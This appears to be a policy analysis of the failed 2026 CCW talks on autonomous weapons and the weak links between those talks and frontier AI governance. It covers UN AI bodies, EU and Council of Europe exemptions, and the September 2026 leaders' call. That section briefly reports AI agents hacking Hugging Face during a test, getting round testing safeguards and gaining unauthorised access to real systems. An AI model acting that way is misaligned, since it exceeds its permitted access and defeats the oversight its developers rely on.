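The review conference began with a dispute unrelated to autonomous weapons. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, without "politicised" remarks, and wanted any state to be able to stop them. It was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to these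 conditions too. Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on the opening day, and the parties never adopted one. Because the CCW works by consensus, a dispute over Ukraine could hold up talks on autonomous weapons.

Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes in detail how the wording changed at the end of the week. A clear majority had backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the main parts of that proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The alternatives were "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

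On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Nobody seemed to know what it meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night the treaty's supporters made concessions on its legal status. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same kind of instrument without that presumption.

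At about two in the morning, the draft text said states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft had dropped both and said states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference ended just before five, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises in *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

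Russia opposed the word "negotiate" even after the treaty itself had been dropped. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. "Negotiate" also implies that states mean to reach a deal, whereas a state can "elaborate" for years without offering anything. In September Russia had told the preparatory committee that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions", and it got roughly that. The majority gave up more because it had more to lose if the talks lapsed.

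The United States objected to binding law, arguing in a paper of 4 November that states could update a non-binding document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for the outcome, but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are Russia's. It is therefore uncertain whether the United States would have blocked a negotiating mandate on its own, though its paper suggests it would at least have tried to weaken one.

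Other reports support Løvold's account of the result. According to 日本時事新聞, the decision in the final document does not contain the word "negotiate", and ABC News carried an Associated Press report that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The final document does not record who objected to what, so accounts of the last night depend on people who were in or near the closed room.

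The parties endorsed the September elements. The GGE's new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the group must now write an instrument and not just its elements. In its 2028 report, the group is to recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, but it must also agree on that report by consensus. The GGE will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. Tegmark was harsher, telling the Associated Press that states would "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" while the weapons enabled atrocities. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity but considered the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations a strong signal.

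### Is existing law enough?

Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Turkey share the American preference for guidelines over a treaty. The argument for guidelines is that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, so a commander who attacks civilians commits a crime whether a person or a program picked the target. The United States adds that autonomous functions, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. India worries about stigmatising a technology that is still changing.

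Japan says it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. In 2024 it asked for "effective" rules rather than binding ones, and wanted every state with the technology to take part. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not these neighbours.

China's position is harder to classify. It told the preparatory committee that it supports the "continuous development of rules" through consensus, and it has said before that it could support a ban. But it has defined autonomous weapons so narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they are running, that such a ban would require an army to give up almost nothing.

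Existing law does not settle how well a commander must understand a weapon before using it. Russia wants each state to decide that for itself, while Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If the law already obliges commanders to foresee the effects of an attack, a requirement that weapons be predictable should add little to a law-abiding army's obligations. The delegations nevertheless deleted the word. The United States may have feared that courts or allies would read more into it than Washington intended, but that would be a reason to define the word carefully rather than delete it.

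### What the talks did achieve

The agreed description of the weapons is probably the most useful result. American diplomats told the preparatory committee that such a description had "long eluded us", and a future treaty could begin with it even if states negotiated that treaty outside the CCW. The wording on human control is vaguer, but states that oppose a treaty have now accepted that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law.

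The number of states that want a treaty has also grown. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and the Guardian put the number at more than 100.

The talks have also trained officials to negotiate about military AI, as Aguirre hoped. Switzerland credited the CCW's members with "substantial expertise and capacity", and lawyers, officers and engineers have spent years arguing over the same paragraphs. But opponents of a treaty learned too, and the delegations with the most lawyers in September were the ones that removed the safeguards.

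The consensus rule explains why there are no treaty negotiations, since a majority vote would have started them, but not why the United States and Russia oppose a treaty. Asking for too much does not fully explain the failure either. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would cover the slaughterbots that Aguirre wanted to start with, yet it did not get into even a non-binding text. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear launches, which needed only two governments, looks like a better candidate for the easiest first agreement.

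### Where a treaty could still come from

The GGE could recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but only if Russia accepts what it refused in November and the United States drops its preference for guidelines before its next president takes office in January 2029. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. But such a conference probably could not adopt a protocol over Russia's objection.

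The General Assembly could open negotiations itself, but so far it has only urged the CCW parties to do so. Not all of the 163 states that voted for the October draft want to move the talks to New York. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned the United Nations preparatory committee against taking the subject outside the CCW. South Korea, Britain and Japan also want to keep it there, though November's result may change some minds.

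Willing states could also negotiate among themselves, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare such a process before the conference opened. Negotiating this way is probably the quickest way to get a treaty, but it would give the United States, Russia and China no practice in keeping an agreement with one another.

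## Has frontier AI governance drawn on the weapons talks?

Frontier AI governance has drawn very little on the weapons talks, as far as its documents show. The UN's new AI bodies are not allowed to discuss military AI, and the leaders who called for control of frontier models in September 2026 were reacting to that summer's AI incidents. The clearest trace of the weapons campaign is in the vocabulary of FLI, which campaigns on both subjects. There is somewhat better evidence that worry about general-purpose AI has drawn attention to autonomous weapons.

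### The UN's AI bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others compare approaches. Neither can make rules, but they are the nearest thing to global institutions for general-purpose AI. Any influence from the weapons talks should therefore be visible in them.

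The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to "the non-military domain". It refers to six earlier resolutions, but to neither of the two the Assembly had already passed on autonomous weapons.

Diplomats tightened this restriction as they drafted. In one draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had promised the two bodies. In the next draft they applied to the resolution itself, and in the final text they apply to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The drafters probably left out military questions for the reason Aguirre gave, to make agreement easier. Some governments may also have seen the weapons talks in Geneva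 stall and wanted to keep that dispute out of a new forum, but this is a guess.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) stays within the panel's mandate. It leaves out autonomous weapons, and even chemical and biological misuse where that concerns the military. It lists more than a dozen places where AI developers, governments and scientists already talk, from the AI summits to the standards bodies, but not the CCW. The panel also found that nobody has turned human oversight of AI into a measurable requirement. States in Geneva have argued for a decade about what human control means in practice, but the panel's mandate stops it from using what they learned.

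The separation runs both ways. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a 2024 resolution, excludes civilian AI.

Expertise from the weapons talks seems to have spread to discussions of other military uses of AI. In December 2025 the Assembly decided to hold three days of exchanges on these uses in June 2026, and chose Geneva over New York. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) interprets the choice of Geneva as a sign that states wanted to use the knowledge built up there during the weapons debate. Yet many governments find even this small extension difficult. When the Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 did when he asked about other military AI a year later.

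### Military exemptions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models but exempts military uses. Recital 24 gives one reason for the exemption, which is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI and lethal force. That leaves the subject to forums like the CCW, though the recital does not mention the CCW or anything agreed there.

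The AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army must therefore comply with the Act, but the Act does not restrict how the army uses the system.

The AI treaty of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes national defence. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council's statute, so the drafters would have had to exclude defence regardless of the weapons talks in Geneva. The treaty's preamble lists the main human rights agreements but no arms control treaty. Like the CCW, the treaty is a framework that states can add to, but so are many other treaties.

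Article 16 does resemble what Aguirre wanted from a weapons treaty. It obliges each party to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments accepted this duty without first agreeing on autonomous weapons.

Weapons campaigners tried to influence both laws. Stop Killer Robots' *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* includes a warning from civil society groups that the two exemptions together would leave a "huge regulatory gap", but both exemptions stayed in the final texts.

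### The leaders' call of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, with others, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The GGE had adopted its text on autonomous weapons 17 days earlier, so any government could easily have borrowed from it.

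The first demand in the Call is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. The nearest equivalent in Geneva was a draft requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, which an army could hardly show without testing them, but American and Russian diplomats removed those words. The remaining measures are for states to apply to their own weapons, and none provides for anything like an independent evaluator.

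The leaders also want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. The Geneva text has a section on accountability, but it covers who is responsible for the use of a weapon. Armies have good reasons not to tell each other how their weapons failed. The information exchanges that Ruhl recommended to donors as an alternative to a treaty are closer to incident reporting than anything in the treaty talks.

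Their last and most ambitious demand is that UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Bruun and colleagues list five parts in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS: a description of the weapons, the laws of war, prohibitions and regulations, other measures for compliance, and accountability. None of these is about an institution, and the CCW meets on a fixed calendar regardless of how capable the weapons have become.

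People who want such an institution have taken their examples from outside the weapons talks. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Bruun and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety, which came out of the AI summits, took the UN's climate panel as its model. These choices are natural because nuclear inspectors and climate scientists have institutions, while the weapons talks have produced a text but no institution.

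The Call and the Geneva text do share a phrase. The leaders wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and human control has been the central idea in the weapons talks for years. This is weak evidence that the Call drew on those talks, because almost every document on AI mentions human oversight, including the resolution that set up the UN panel. The problems also differ, since diplomats in Geneva are discussing how much a commander must understand and decide before an attack, while the Call is about models that get round the tests meant to contain them.

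### The Paris call

On 9 November, a week before the CCW review conference opened, six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed another declaration in Paris. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also accepted independent third-party evaluation under national oversight.

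The declaration lists the earlier work it builds on: the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a G7 meeting on AI in Evian, the Security Council meeting, and the September Call. The CCW isn't on the list.

This is decent evidence for half of the precedent argument. Agreements on AI seem to make further ones easier, as the landmine treaty did for the cluster munitions treaty, and each of these texts is a little more specific than the last. But the sequence grew out of voluntary promises about frontier models. The demand for testing has a similar origin. Bruun and colleagues report that the major companies already assessed dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control before the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gave them a common method.

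### Which governments support both

When the Call first appeared, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it. Eight of those countries had also joined the 42-state declaration of September 2025 on negotiating about autonomous weapons: Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Norway and Spain.

That is 40 per cent of the Call's countries, compared with 33 per cent of all CCW parties, so the overlap is barely more than chance would produce. It has probably grown since, because Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties behind the weapons declaration by August. But 66 is over half the membership, so chance alone would produce more overlap. Most of the eight are also northern or western European states, which tend to sign the same things.

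The countries that pushed hardest for a weapons treaty are a better test. Seven of them proposed at the review conference that negotiations on a protocol start in 2027. Of these, only Ireland signed the Call when it appeared. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not. Bruun and colleagues list 21 main sponsors of the 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and three of them signed. If leading one campaign prepared governments to lead the other, Austria at least should have signed.

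By contrast, Turkey's foreign minister signed the Call, which raises a possible international institution, less than three weeks after Turkish diplomats had told the GGE that its work must not lead to a binding treaty. A government that builds weapons but not frontier models can evidently want international control of the models while resisting it for the weapons.

The Netherlands is the most likely case of carry-over from the weapons talks. A Dutch ambassador chaired the GGE, the Dutch helped start the summits on responsible military AI, and their prime minister signed both the Call and the Paris declaration. The same ministries must have worked on all of this, but neither document shows what the officials took from one subject to the other.

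### The United States and China

Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the Call. France joined the Paris declaration seven weeks later. Britain wants to broker its own global agreement on AI while it leads the G20 in 2027.

The United States resists international governance of civilian AI more broadly than it resists rules on autonomous weapons. In Geneva it has opposed binding law on weapons but offered a non-binding document, while on civilian AI it also rejects the forums. It stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025. When the Assembly chose the members of the scientific panel, an American diplomat said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according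 to the Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet. A year after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with new global governance.

China is more willing to talk. It signed the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a "clique" in technology and promoted open-source models. Bruun and colleagues describe China's plans as mostly about cooperation and helping poorer countries build AI. Those plans would not obviously restrain a Chinese company. This resembles China's support in Geneva for a very narrow ban.

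Russia, which blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons, matters much less for frontier AI. The scientific panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. An agreement between those two would cover almost all of the leading models. This makes the problem simpler than autonomous weapons in one way, but the support of 160 other states could not make up for the absence of either country.

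### FLI's two campaigns

FLI followed its weapons letters with the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. It urged countries not to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit because the text had so little on safety, but 62 signed.

Its demands of 24 September 2026 were more practical. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) calls on every country to make AI companies obtain licences, which would require them to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable. Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges. Governments would also halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself, and exclude from their markets any company that does not meet basic safety requirements.

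Aguirre, who worked out the precedent argument and is now FLI's president and chief executive, did not use it here. He wants governments to protect people from AI companies "just as they do with every other industry". In 2020 he had told a critic to compare the weapons treaty with arms control, not business regulation. Licences and liability are business regulation, and a country can introduce them without waiting for the United States or China.

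Four days later, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call in a *Statement* (2026). He wants countries to invest in technology that can verify how AI hardware is being used, so that an international agreement including both China and the United States becomes possible. He welcomed a proposal from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site inspectors. Brakel did not mention autonomous weapons either, although FLI published its report on the New York weapons forum the same day.

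FLI has not renounced the argument, and it may have thought that a treaty with no negotiations under way was a poor example to cite in support of another. But September 2026 was an ideal time to make the argument, because world leaders were discussing autonomous weapons and frontier AI in the same building in the same week, and FLI was campaigning on both.

The weapons campaign has, however, influenced the language of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark applies the 2015 letter's phrase "meaningful human control" to all AI systems, especially those that could kill. This extends a standard written for weapons to AI in general, roughly as the precedent argument predicts. So far it is one organisation's choice of words, and a government would still have to decide what such control means for a model that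 writes software.

### Influence in the other direction

Tegmark was responding to a dispute over general-purpose AI that had put autonomous weapons in the news. In February 2026 the US Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on the military's use of its models for weapons that kill without human control and for the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused. Tegmark praised Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at other companies for defending these limits, but argued that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy".

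The dispute complicates the idea that weapons are the simpler problem, to be solved first. The military wanted fewer restrictions on models that Anthropic had built for general use, and the company's own rules stood in the way. A treaty that included the United States would have given Anthropic firmer support for its position. Without one, a private company was defending a limit that states had failed to agree on in twelve years of talks. It is hard to know whether the weapons campaign influenced Anthropic's policy, since many people who have never heard of the CCW also dislike the idea of machines that decide to kill.

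Guterres also used the attention on general-purpose AI to press for a weapons treaty. Opening the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, he acknowledged that the meeting was about civilian AI, according to the UN's record of the speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. "But AI does not respect that line," he said, arguing that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He called for international law to ban "killer robots", a subject that the Dialogue's founding resolution excludes. He also argued that in courts, hospitals and policing, machines may inform a decision but humans must make it and answer for it. Jones had made the same connection in 2020, though Guterres presented the two as parallel rules and did not make one depend on the other.

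Guterres had wanted a weapons treaty long before the Dialogue existed, so the meeting mainly gave him an audience for that view. He warned of killer robots again at the General Assembly in September, the day before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for common safety standards. Governments' votes on autonomous weapons barely changed in October.
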